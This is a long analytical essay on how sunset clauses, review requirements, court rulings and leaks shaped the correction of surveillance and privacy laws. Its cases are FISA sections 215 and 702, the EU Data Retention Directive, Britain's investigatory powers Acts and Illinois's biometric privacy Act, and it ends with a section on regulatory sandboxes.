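Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it seven times between December 2005 and May 2011, first for five weeks and finally for four years. In March 2006, Congress made 14 of the Act's 16 expiring powers permanent but gave section 215 another expiry date. It also required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation.

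Two months later, the surveillance court accepted that nearly all American phone records could be relevant, because investigators needed the whole set to find the few calls that mattered. The National Security Agency (NSA) used this ruling to collect the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' calls in bulk, but not their content. Members of Congress could learn about the programme only through classified briefings. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in the 2011 debate that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Act, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining what he meant.

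On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a secret order, leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that made Verizon hand over its call records every day. That December a federal judge found the programme probably unconstitutional, but another upheld it eleven days later. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that section 215 did not authorize the programme. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

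Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, 2015. Under the Act, phone companies kept their own records, and the government had to request those connected with a specific term, such as a suspect's number. The correction came 13 years and seven months after the PATRIOT Act, and about a year and a half after the first court ruling against the programme.

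### Whether the leak or the deadline drove the reform

Expiry dates did not lead to reform while the programme was secret. Congress faced four between 2009 and 2011 and renewed section 215 unchanged each time.

The leak alone was not enough to change the law either. For almost two years after it, members of Congress knew about the programme but had no deadline for acting. In July 2013 the House rejected an amendment to stop the programme by 217 votes to 205. In May 2014 it passed an early version of the USA FREEDOM Act, but in November the bill won only 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed to advance.

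By 2015 the leak had made the surveillance public, and section 215 was due to expire on June 1. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to extend the section unchanged until 2020. The House instead passed a revised reform bill by 338 votes to 88. The Senate blocked that bill on May 23. The power lapsed at the start of June 1, and the next day the Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 32. The lapse was the main thing that had changed between the two Senate votes. The leak probably created the demand for reform, and the expiry date forced the Senate to choose between accepting reform and losing the power.

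A court ruling also helped. On May 7, a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 did not authorize bulk collection, so simply extending the section would no longer have given the programme a secure legal basis. But the judges let the programme continue for the time being, partly because the approaching expiry date meant Congress would soon have to debate it.

Section 215 lapsed again on March 15, 2020, and this time Congress did not restore it. The NSA had already shut down the narrower phone records programme, after phone companies kept sending it records it had no right to receive. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills. President Trump was angry that the FBI had used a different part of the law to monitor Carter Page, an adviser to his 2016 campaign. He then threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. After the lapse, the FBI could still use section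 215 in investigations that had begun before it. For new ones it had to return to the rules from before 2001, which covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms.

### Section 702 and its renewals

Congress enacted section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It let the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a certification with their rules for choosing targets and handling the data. The surveillance court could approve the certification for up to a year. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

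The government may not target Americans, but it collects their communications with its targets. If a target in Lahore emails a cousin in Chicago, the agencies can keep the emails, and the FBI can later search for them without a warrant, using the cousin's email address. Critics call this a backdoor search.

Congress renewed section 702 for five years in 2012 and for almost six in 2018. The next renewal was harder. *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) recounts that in 2022 the surveillance court found the FBI had run about 278,000 improper searches for Americans. The FBI had searched for people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and for people protesting the killing of George Floyd. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) attributes the improper searches more to confusion and incompetence than to malice.

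The 2024 renewal made 56 changes. FBI staff needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and with limited exceptions they could not search solely for evidence of a crime. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Marquis explains that House Speaker Mike Johnson limited the renewal to two years to win more votes. That fits Gersen's view that a temporary law is easier to pass.

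The same law widened the power. A company had successfully argued in the surveillance court that it was not the kind of provider the government could compel to help. Congress then wrote a much broader definition than it needed to cover that kind of company. The reported target was data centres, but critics feared that the definition could reach coffee shops and landlords, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a supporter of section 702, promised to narrow the definition later, but his fix never became law. The deadline gave both sides a chance to add what they wanted to a bill that Congress felt it had to pass.

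It is also unclear how much the 56 changes achieved. CyberScoop reports that the FBI's count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that widespread improper searching had stopped. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, credits the 2024 law with a dramatic effect. But the count had already fallen by more than half before Congress passed the law, and many of the changes wrote into law what the FBI was already doing.

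The inspector general also found that the FBI had left some searches out of its count. An FBI system let staff filter a target's communications by participant, and the FBI did not treat this as searching. Gerstell says most of these searches would probably have complied with the rules, but concedes that nobody has the data to be sure. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly ruled that using such a filter to find information about an American counts as a search, and the government planned to appeal.

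### From two short extensions to a lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. The White House wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes, while many members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement. Both houses agreed to a ten-day extension on April 17, and President Trump signed it the next day (AP, 2026).

The House then passed a three-year renewal, but added a ban, which some Republicans wanted, on a digital currency issued by the central bank. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, refused to support the bill. On April 30, hours before the deadline, Congress approved another short extension instead. The House vote was 261 to 111 (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). The extension replaced "April 30, 2026" in the 2008 law with "June 12, 2026" (U.S. Congress, 2026).

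Wyden had agreed to support the extension in return for help getting the surveillance court's March opinion published. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to release it within 15 days, so that senators could read it before debating a longer renewal. In late June, after the law had expired, the administration still had not published the opinion.

By early June, negotiators seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal of section 702 with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal agency that oversees housing finance and was known for using that job to attack people Trump saw as enemies. Democrats who had long supported the law refused to renew it while Pulte was his choice. Jim Himes,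 the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, compared giving Pulte access to the data to putting a machine gun "in the hand of a 5-year-old". Seven Senate Republicans also voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal, according to *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026).

On June 11 the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension of Section 702, to July 2. Only seven Democrats voted for it, and 19 Republicans voted against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The bill's sponsors used a procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so it fell 80 votes short of the 278 it needed, according to the U.S. Congress record. The House then left for a recess. A few hours after the vote, Trump named the prosecutor Jay Clayton as his permanent nominee but said Pulte would still fill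 the post for a short while. Section 702 expired at the end of June 12, for the first time since 2008.

Civil liberties groups reject the idea that Pulte alone caused the lapse. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) points out that Congress had been unable to pass a long renewal before he was chosen, because many members of both parties wanted reform. The April votes support that argument. But the House did pass a short extension in April, with 261 votes, while an even shorter one in June received fewer than 200. The dispute over Pulte best explains why Congress did not pass another short extension, although the dispute over warrants is the better explanation for why it still had no long-term law by June.

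### How collection outlived the law

Under a transition clause in the 2008 law, any "order, authorization, or directive" issued under section 702 stays in force until its own expiry date, even if the section has ended. The surveillance court approved a one-year certification on March 17, 2026, so the government can keep collecting under it until March 17, 2027, just over nine months after section 702 lapsed.

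Some members of Congress doubted this would work. Himes said no court had tested the theory. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House intelligence committee, feared that companies would lose their protection from customers' lawsuits and stop cooperating.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) gives good reasons to expect companies to comply. The transition clause expressly preserves their protection from lawsuits, and the surveillance court can still order a company to obey and hold it in contempt if it refuses. In 2008 the court considered a similar clause in the Protect America Act, the temporary law that section 702 replaced, and ruled that orders to a provider, later identified as Yahoo, remained in effect after that law expired. Himes was right that nobody had tested section 702's own clause, but the earlier case makes a successful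 challenge unlikely. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and that a company that refused to comply would face fines of $250,000 a day.

A transition clause makes sense for an investigation already under way, since an abrupt end could lose information that nobody can recover. But this clause also let the FBI keep searching for Americans' communications without a warrant after the June 12 lapse, even though reformers had wanted to require warrants or end the searches. The surveillance court continued to supervise the FBI under the old rules.

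In June 2026 most members expected collection to continue even if the law lapsed, which probably also made them readier to let it lapse. In 2015, by contrast, the Senate had changed its vote on section 215 within ten days. The end of the certification is a much firmer deadline, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 required neither. With almost 350,000 targets, the government would have to file nearly a thousand applications a day to cover them all in a year, and many targets would not meet the probable-cause standard.

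The president may also try to act without Congress. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. President Clinton used emergency powers in a similar way to keep export controls in force after their statute expired in 1994. A surveillance order like this would remove much of the leverage that an expiry date is supposed to give Congress.

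### The argument over the next deadline

In November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of the Congress that would sit from January. That gave supporters of section 702 a reason to renew it before the new members arrived. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes, a Democrat, wanted to finish before January because, he said, the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) makes the same prediction but treats it as a reason to wait. On November 12, Demand Progress, a campaign group, and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders to keep section 702 out of the defence bill.

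Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the law was still lapsed on November 20 and that Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described the law as lapsed and collection as continuing.

The government says that expiry dates endanger an essential power. More than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under section 702. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA told Congress that delay would put lives at risk. The administration also says section 702 helped stop a terrorist attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. These are good reasons to have the power, but they don't show how much it would be hindered by requiring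 a warrant for searches about Americans. Intelligence agencies say a warrant requirement would badly slow urgent investigations. Marquis adds that the FBI often searches early, before it has enough evidence for a warrant.

Expiry dates have drawbacks. To win each renewal, the agencies have to publish examples of what the power has achieved, and George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, complains that this shows adversaries what the agencies can do. Gerstell thought it irresponsible to accept any risk from the June lapse that Congress could have removed with a vote, though he did not think the risk was horrific.

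Civil liberties groups reply that without a deadline Congress would have little reason to reconsider a secret power. Courts can rarely correct such a power, because plaintiffs have to show that it affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government had collected their communications. A judge in Brooklyn did rule in December 2024 that the FBI should have had a warrant for searches in a terrorism case, but the surveillance court takes the opposite view. Brookings calls the expiry date a "forcing function" and says it also gives the agencies an incentive to follow the rules between renewals. The fall in FBI searches before the 2024 renewal is consistent with such an incentive, although the surveillance court was also criticizing the FBI at the time.

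Deadlines can help opponents of reform as much as reformers. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* accuses congressional leaders of bringing up renewals without allowing amendments and warning that surveillance would "go dark" if members refused. Members who want a warrant requirement must then accept an unchanged law or take the blame for a lapse. The transition clause weakened that threat, which may be its main benefit to reformers. EPIC also warns that the government wants to use AI to analyze data it has collected on Americans without a warrant, which would raise the stakes of the next renewal.

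### The European review of 2011

The European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive on March 15, 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London. It required member states to make phone and internet companies store records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of calls or messages. Each country decided when its police could see the records.

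Article 14 required the European Commission to evaluate the directive by September 15, 2010, and to consider whether it needed amending. The Commission published its evaluation seven months late, on April 18, 2011. It thought stored records were valuable to the police but found serious faults in the directive. The directive was meant to help fight serious crime but did not define it, and some countries used the records for much more than serious crime. About 90 percent of the records that authorities obtained were no more than six months old, which made it hard to justify keeping everyone's records for two years. The Commission said it would propose a revised directive.

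The Commission never proposed an amendment to the Data Retention Directive. Article 14 set no deadline for acting on the Commission's evaluation, and the European Parliament and national governments could not amend the directive without a Commission proposal. Meanwhile, the Commission kept enforcing the law it had criticized. It took Germany to court for failing to implement the directive, and in May 2013 it won a €3 million penalty against Sweden for implementing it late.

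The correction came from a lawsuit unrelated to the review. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, had sued in Dublin in August 2006, four years before the evaluation was due. On April 8, 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the whole directive invalid. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime could justify storing some records. But the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It also set no criteria for deciding whether to keep a given record for six months or two years.

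The delay after notice was ten days short of three years, counting from the Commission's evaluation. If an earlier national ruling counts as notice, the delay was four and a half years. In October 2009, Romania's constitutional court struck down the country's law implementing the directive and objected to storing everyone's records at all.

Congress took about half as long as the EU to end bulk collection after the first authoritative finding against it. But the NSA collected phone records under section 215 for nine and a half years, from May 2006 until new rules took effect in November 2015, while the EU's data retention directive lasted about eight. Opponents could sue over the directive within months because it was a public law. The NSA programme was secret for seven years, and section 215's expiry dates did not lead Congress to correct it in that time because most legislators did not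 know about it.

The US and EU cases also differed in that Congress acted after a sensational leak and could write its own bill. A review clause might have worked better in the EU if it had made the Commission propose an amendment by a set date, or explain publicly why none was needed.

### Britain's two Acts

The British rules that made phone companies store records were based on the directive, so the 2014 ruling put their legality in doubt. Parliament replaced them with the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014. Ministers introduced the bill on July 14, and it became law three days later. The act let ministers require companies to keep records for up to 12 months.

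Because Parliament had acted so fast, the Act was to expire at the end of 2016. It also required David Anderson, the lawyer who independently reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, to examine the government's surveillance powers and report by May 1, 2015, which was 20 months before the expiry date.

The government published Anderson's report in June 2015 and a draft bill that November. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 became law on November 29, 2016, a month before the 2014 Act was due to expire. Parliament had renewed the 1903 motor law for decades, together with other expiring laws, but it let the 2014 Act end on the date it had set.

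The new Act gave the government wider powers than the old one, but with stricter supervision. Ministers could make companies keep internet connection records, which show the websites and online services a device has used, but not the individual pages. The Act also gave a clearer legal basis to the bulk interception and hacking that the agencies were already doing. In return, after a minister had signed one of the most intrusive warrants or an order for a company to store records, a senior judge had to approve it.

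Parliament passed the 2016 Act before the Court of Justice had ruled on a challenge to the 2014 Act. On December 21, 2016, ten days before the 2014 Act expired, the court ruled that EU law did not allow countries to store everyone's records indiscriminately. In April 2018 the High Court in London found that the 2016 Act also broke EU law, because officials could see stored records without independent approval and for reasons other than serious crime. The High Court gave ministers about six months to fix this, and they changed the Act by regulation that October.

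The 2016 Act has no expiry date, but it required the home secretary to report on how it was working after about five and a half years. That report appeared in February 2023, and Anderson followed it with another review in June. Unlike the European evaluation, this review led to new legislation, the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which mostly made changes the agencies wanted. It relaxed the safeguards for large sets of personal data in which people have little expectation of privacy, and it made it easier to search internet connection records for suspects the agencies had not yet identified.

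## Illinois's biometric privacy law and the size of its damages

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) limits what private companies can collect about people, whereas the surveillance laws covered what governments could collect. The legislature has hardly changed those limits since, but it corrected the damages after a 2023 court ruling exposed one employer to damages that the company estimated at more than $17 billion.

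### A consent form and a right to sue

Illinois passed the Act after the bankruptcy of Pay by Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. It had stored their finger scans with their names, addresses and credit card numbers, and Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right* recounts that thousands of customers wondered what would happen to the data. Other companies were testing finger scanners in the state's grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators reasoned in the opening findings of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 095-0994* that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

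The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a signed release. An employer may make signing a condition of the job. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person. It may not sell the data and usually needs consent to share it. The Act exempts government agencies, their contractors and many financial institutions.

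Most of this costs very little. An employer with a fingerprint time clock needs a written policy and a signed form from each worker.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. For each violation, a winner can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or the actual loss if that is greater. A judge can also issue an injunction and make the company pay the winner's legal fees. The ACLU of Illinois' *SB 2400* describes the penalties for negligence as "minimal", which is true for one person whose fingerprint a company took once. Hardly anyone would sue alone over $1,000, but lawyers can combine thousands of such claims in a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

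The 2008 text did not explain how to count violations when a company scans the same finger every morning.

The legislators knew they were acting early. They wrote that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known", and they created a 27-member committee to study the subject. The committee was to report before January 1, 2009, when the section creating it expired. All its members had to be in place four months before the report, by the end of August 2008, but the Act did not take effect until October 3. LegiScan's *IL HB0742* (2009) records that a bill to create a new committee died in the House.

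Even if the committee had reported on time, its report would probably not have helped with the damages, because its main job was to examine how state and local governments handled biometric data. A review can be scheduled too early as well as too late, and this one would have finished before companies had any experience of being sued.

### From a few lawsuits to a few thousand

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *ILR Briefly A Bad Match Illinois and the Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2021) found hardly any lawsuits under the Act in its first eight years, before a court approved the first class settlement in 2016. The number then grew steadily until 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people could sue without showing actual harm.

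The Chamber, a business lobby, blames that ruling for a "flood" of cases. But requiring proof of harm would have defeated much of the Act's purpose. A thief might use a stolen fingerprint years after a company lost it, and the victim would have trouble proving which company had lost it.

Lawyers filed more than 1,000 class actions between 2019 and March 2022, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *No end in sight biometrics litigation trends* (2022). Reuters counted nearly 2,000 lawsuits from 2017 to February 2023, as cited in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023). Many defendants were ordinary employers with fingerprint time clocks, including hospitals and trucking firms.

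In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court issued two more rulings that increased what those employers might owe. The justices ruled unanimously in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* that people had five years to sue, Capitol News Illinois reported. They split four to three in the second case, *Cothron v. White Castle*.

Latrina Cothron had sued White Castle, a hamburger chain, over the collection of her fingerprints. The Seventh Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, asked the Illinois Supreme Court when a claim under the Act arises. If a claim arose only at the first scan, the five-year period for suing would start then, and a company that no one sued in that time could keep scanning the same worker without ever having to get her consent. If a new claim arose at every scan, each scan would start its own five-year period.

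On February 17, 2023, the majority chose the second reading, which it thought the plain language required, since a company that scans a finger without consent collects the print again each time. But the Act set damages of $1,000 or $5,000 for "each violation", so a ruling about deadlines also seemed to multiply the damages.

### The arithmetic of a time clock

Suppose an employer has 50 workers who scan a finger when they arrive and leave, 250 days a year, and it never asked them to sign a release. At $1,000 for each of the year's 25,000 scans, the employer could owe $25 million. If each worker could recover only once, it would owe $50,000.

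| Basis for damages | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan, one year | $25 million | $125 million |
| Every scan, five years | $125 million | $625 million |
| One recovery per worker | $50,000 | $250,000 |

If the same workers also clocked out and back in for lunch, damages counted per scan would double, although their privacy would be no worse. The total depends on how often workers scan, which has little to do with the harm, and this is the strongest reason for calling the penalty overreach. The robocall ban's $1,500 penalty also adds up quickly, but each unlawful call bothers somebody again.

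White Castle told the court that it could owe more than $17 billion. Jaworski and Herman point out in *Each Scan an Accrual* that this was the company's own estimate, and White Castle had an obvious reason to make it large. At $1,000 per scan, $17 billion represents 17 million scans.

The majority did not think the legislature had intended to authorize an award that would cause "the financial destruction of a business". But it left the solution to legislators and "respectfully suggest[ed]" that they review the Act and clarify how courts should assess damages. White Castle asked for a rehearing, which the court denied on July 18, 2023, over a dissent. The Washington Legal Foundation circulated that dissent in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023).

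### One recovery per person

Illinois legislators had already tried to change the Act. In the 2021–2022 session, House Bill 559 would have amended five sections, including the one on damages. Senate Bill 602 would have added a new section and amended three of those five, but not the one on damages. In the next session, House Bill 2252 proposed changes to the same five sections as House Bill 559. None of the three bills became law.

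The amendment that did pass took effect on August 2, 2024, and was much narrower. A company that collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method more than once now commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. The same limit applies when a company repeatedly sends someone's data to the same recipient. The legislature also made clear that an electronic signature counts as a written release. The current text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) still contains the consent rules, the damages of $1,000 and $5,000, and the right to sue.

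"One recovery per person" is a slight simplification, because the limit on disclosures applies to each recipient separately. An employer that sent fingerprints to a payroll firm and a cloud storage firm might owe damages for each, but the amount would not increase with the length of time its staff worked.

The Act was almost 16 years old when it was corrected. It produced hardly any lawsuits in its first eight years, and until *Cothron* nobody could be sure that courts would count every scan as a separate violation. Counting from that ruling, the delay after notice was under 18 months.

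The Act had no sunset clause, and its study committee had lapsed long before, so no built-in deadline forced the amendment. Wyrick's *Illinois Adopts Business-Favorable Amendment to Biometric Information Privacy Act* presents the amendment as the legislature's response to the court. The ruling gave legislators a specific question to settle, and leaving it unsettled would have been expensive for companies. The bill's narrow scope probably also helped, since supporters of the Act could accept a limit on repeated damages without giving up the consent requirement or private lawsuits.

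### Cases already in court

The amendment did not mention pending lawsuits. Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) reports that federal trial judges disagreed about whether the new limit applied to those lawsuits. Three of the cases went to the Seventh Circuit together, after judges had decided that the limit was not retroactive.

Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that Union Pacific, a railway company, made him scan his fingerprints when he entered and left its facilities. He alleged about 1,500 scans, which would come to $7.5 million in damages at $5,000 each. John Gregg and Brandon Willis sued two transport companies over biometric time clocks, and the claims on behalf of Willis's fellow workers totaled billions of dollars.

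Under Illinois law, when an amendment doesn't say whether it applies to pending cases, courts apply it to them if it changes procedures or remedies, but not if it changes people's substantive rights and duties. The amendment's classification therefore determined how much the companies might owe. Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity* that one judge remarked in February that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change".

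On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit (2026) ruled for the companies in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick explain in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* that the court treated the amendment as a change of remedy. The legislature had amended section 20 of the Act, which deals with damages, but not the duties in section 15, so people could still sue on the same grounds and only the award changed.

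The workers replied that *Cothron* had made every scan a separate violation, and that turning thousands of violations into one took away rights they already had. The amendment's wording gives them some support. It says a company that scans someone repeatedly "has committed a single violation", which seems to change more than the award.

The Seventh Circuit answered that *Cothron* was about when a claim arises, and did not decide what "violation" means when a court calculates damages. This seems the better reading, because the Illinois justices had asked the legislature to clarify how courts should assess damages, and they would have had little reason to ask if they thought they had just settled it. Still, many lawyers had understood *Cothron* to allow damages for every scan, and Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* describes the amendment as overturning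 it.

The court also drew attention to the words "at most". Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* explains that a plaintiff might therefore get less than the full $1,000 or $5,000, even after thousands of scans.

*Clay* doesn't bind Illinois's courts. The federal judges were predicting what the state's supreme court would decide, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted in the spring of 2026 that no Illinois appellate court had addressed the question. The ruling may send more of these cases to state courts, because a class action generally needs more than $5 million at stake to qualify for federal court under the main class-action statute. At $1,000 a person, that takes more than 5,000 people. Workers have five years to sue, so some can still sue until August 2029 over scans made before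 the amendment.

The delay after notice was a little over three years when measured to *Clay*, instead of under 18 months. The legislature could probably have avoided the additional 20 months by including one sentence about pending cases. Until *Clay*, companies that were already being sued, which faced the largest liability, could not rely on the correction.

### Ruinous threats and actual payments

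Businesses argue that the Act threatened to destroy companies over paperwork. McDermott Will & Emery's *Justices Knowingly Interpret BIPA to Include ‘Annihilative,’ ‘Punitive’ and ‘Crippling Liability’* makes this complaint in its title. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks the Act has led to more litigation abuse than consumer protection. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, says that after *Cothron*, plaintiffs' lawyers often used the threat of enormous damages to inflate their settlement demands.

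Settlements could be far smaller than the damages companies theoretically faced. The sandwich chain Pret A Manger paid $677,000 to settle a claim over fingerprint time clocks that covered about 800 workers, the National Law Review reports. That is roughly $850 each before legal fees, less than the damages for one negligent violation. One settlement can't show what employers typically paid, and even a remote risk of bankruptcy can make a company pay more than a claim is worth. But the Pret settlement is a useful check on the theoretical totals, which assume that a court would award the full sum for every scan.

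Supporters of Illinois's biometric privacy law told Capitol News Illinois in 2023 that the lawsuits meant it was working exactly as it should. In 2021, no other state's biometric privacy law let individuals sue. Some newer laws, including Colorado's AI Act, leave enforcement to an attorney general. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, lists settlements of $650 million with Facebook, $100 million with Google, $92 million with TikTok and $35 million with Snap. Courts handled all four in 2021 and 2022.

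The Act also changed how Clearview AI operates. Clearview copied photographs from public websites to build what it calls a search engine for faces. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger can find other pictures of that person, with links to the websites they came from. Private companies used it to identify people in surveillance footage. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Act, and in a May 2022 settlement Clearview accepted a permanent injunction against giving private parties access unless it complies with the Act. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

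These are good reasons to keep the Act but weaker reasons to object to the amendment. The Facebook and Clearview settlements came before *Cothron*, so neither relied on an authoritative ruling that every scan was a separate violation. The most useful part of the ACLU's settlement was the injunction, and the amendment did not affect courts' power to issue one.

The amendment weakens the Act in one respect. Once a company has unlawfully collected a worker's fingerprint, it owes her nothing more for collecting it again. An employer that discovers its mistake therefore has less financial reason to stop using its fingerprint time clock. Some incentive remains, because each new hire can still bring a claim and a company that knowingly continues risks paying $5,000 a person instead of $1,000.

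A separate class action against Clearview gives a rough idea of what the right to sue was worth. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 it agreed to give people in its database the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million in January 2024. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the settlement, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The trial judge attributed the differences to the strength of the claims under each state's laws.

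Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected on behalf of two people in the last category. It argued that victims would be endorsing the business they were complaining about, since they would profit if it grew. The Seventh Circuit set aside the settlement on July 13, 2026, but on the ground that nobody had represented only the people who were to receive one share. The court did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company, and it thought the ranking of the state claims might well be correct.

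### Large classes after the amendment

The two counts of lawsuits stop before August 2024, so they cannot show whether the amendment reduced filings. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) warned that plaintiffs continued to sue often and that a large class could still mean large damages. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected *Clay* to lower the value of settlements.

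The amendment stopped damages from growing with the number of scans, but they still grow with the number of people scanned. It therefore helps a trucking company with a few hundred drivers much more than a company with millions of users. Young (2026) reported in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that Apple faces a class action over face scans in its Photos app that could be worth up to $32.5 billion. The Seventh Circuit had declined to hear Apple's appeal against letting the case proceed as a class action. The potential damages, reported two years after the amendment, are nearly twice White Castle's estimate. They equal $5,000 each for 6.5 million people, or about half the population of Illinois.

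It is harder to say whether $32.5 billion would be out of proportion for Apple than it was for White Castle. Apple's possible bill is large because so many people may have a claim, and a fixed sum per person at least rises with the number of people affected. But claimants don't have to prove a loss, and the Act doesn't cap the total. In October 2026, a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*).

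New products still lead to new cases. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* reports a proposed class action alleging that the Grok chatbot unlawfully collects and stores the biometric data of people who upload photos of their faces for editing. If a user uploaded a hundred photos of her face and Grok scanned each one by the same method, the amendment would let her recover only once for the collection.

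## Regulatory sandboxes, and whether trials led to amended laws

Illinois legislators found out how much their biometric privacy law could cost employers only after years of lawsuits. A regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for a few supervised firms, is meant to produce such evidence earlier and at less risk. Britain opened the first one, for financial firms, in 2016. Within four years, 57 countries had a total of 73 sandboxes for financial technology, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). Figures on how many firms entered these programmes are much easier to find than figures on how many laws changed afterwards.

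### From application to exit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, announced its sandbox in November 2015 and admitted the first group a year later. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Firms apply, and the FCA selects those that have a genuinely new product, would benefit British consumers and need the regulator's help. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test and complete the paperwork for a restricted authorization. The firm then sells to a limited number of customers for six months and reports regularly to the FCA. At the end it submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and often applies for permanent authorization.

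Tests in other sandboxes last from two weeks to two years. Some regulators waive a rule, while others issue a restricted licence or promise by letter not to take enforcement action.

These sandboxes don't require anyone to change the general law after a trial. If a trial shows that a rule is unnecessary, the firm that ran the trial may get a licence, but its competitors still have to obey the rule until someone amends it. Kenya's Capital Markets Authority goes further than most by giving a firm that finishes its test either a licence or temporary permission to operate until the authority adopts new rules. This protects the firm but sets no date for the new rules.

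The FCA's four stated objectives for its sandbox were to get products to market faster, help innovators raise money, let firms test more products, and build in consumer protection. Amending the rules was not one of them.

### What the British funding study measured

Cornelli and colleagues tested whether the sandbox helped firms raise money, using data on British financial technology firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups. Because the FCA chooses promising firms, which might have raised more money anyway, the researchers compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15 percent, or roughly $700,000, more than those that had not yet entered.

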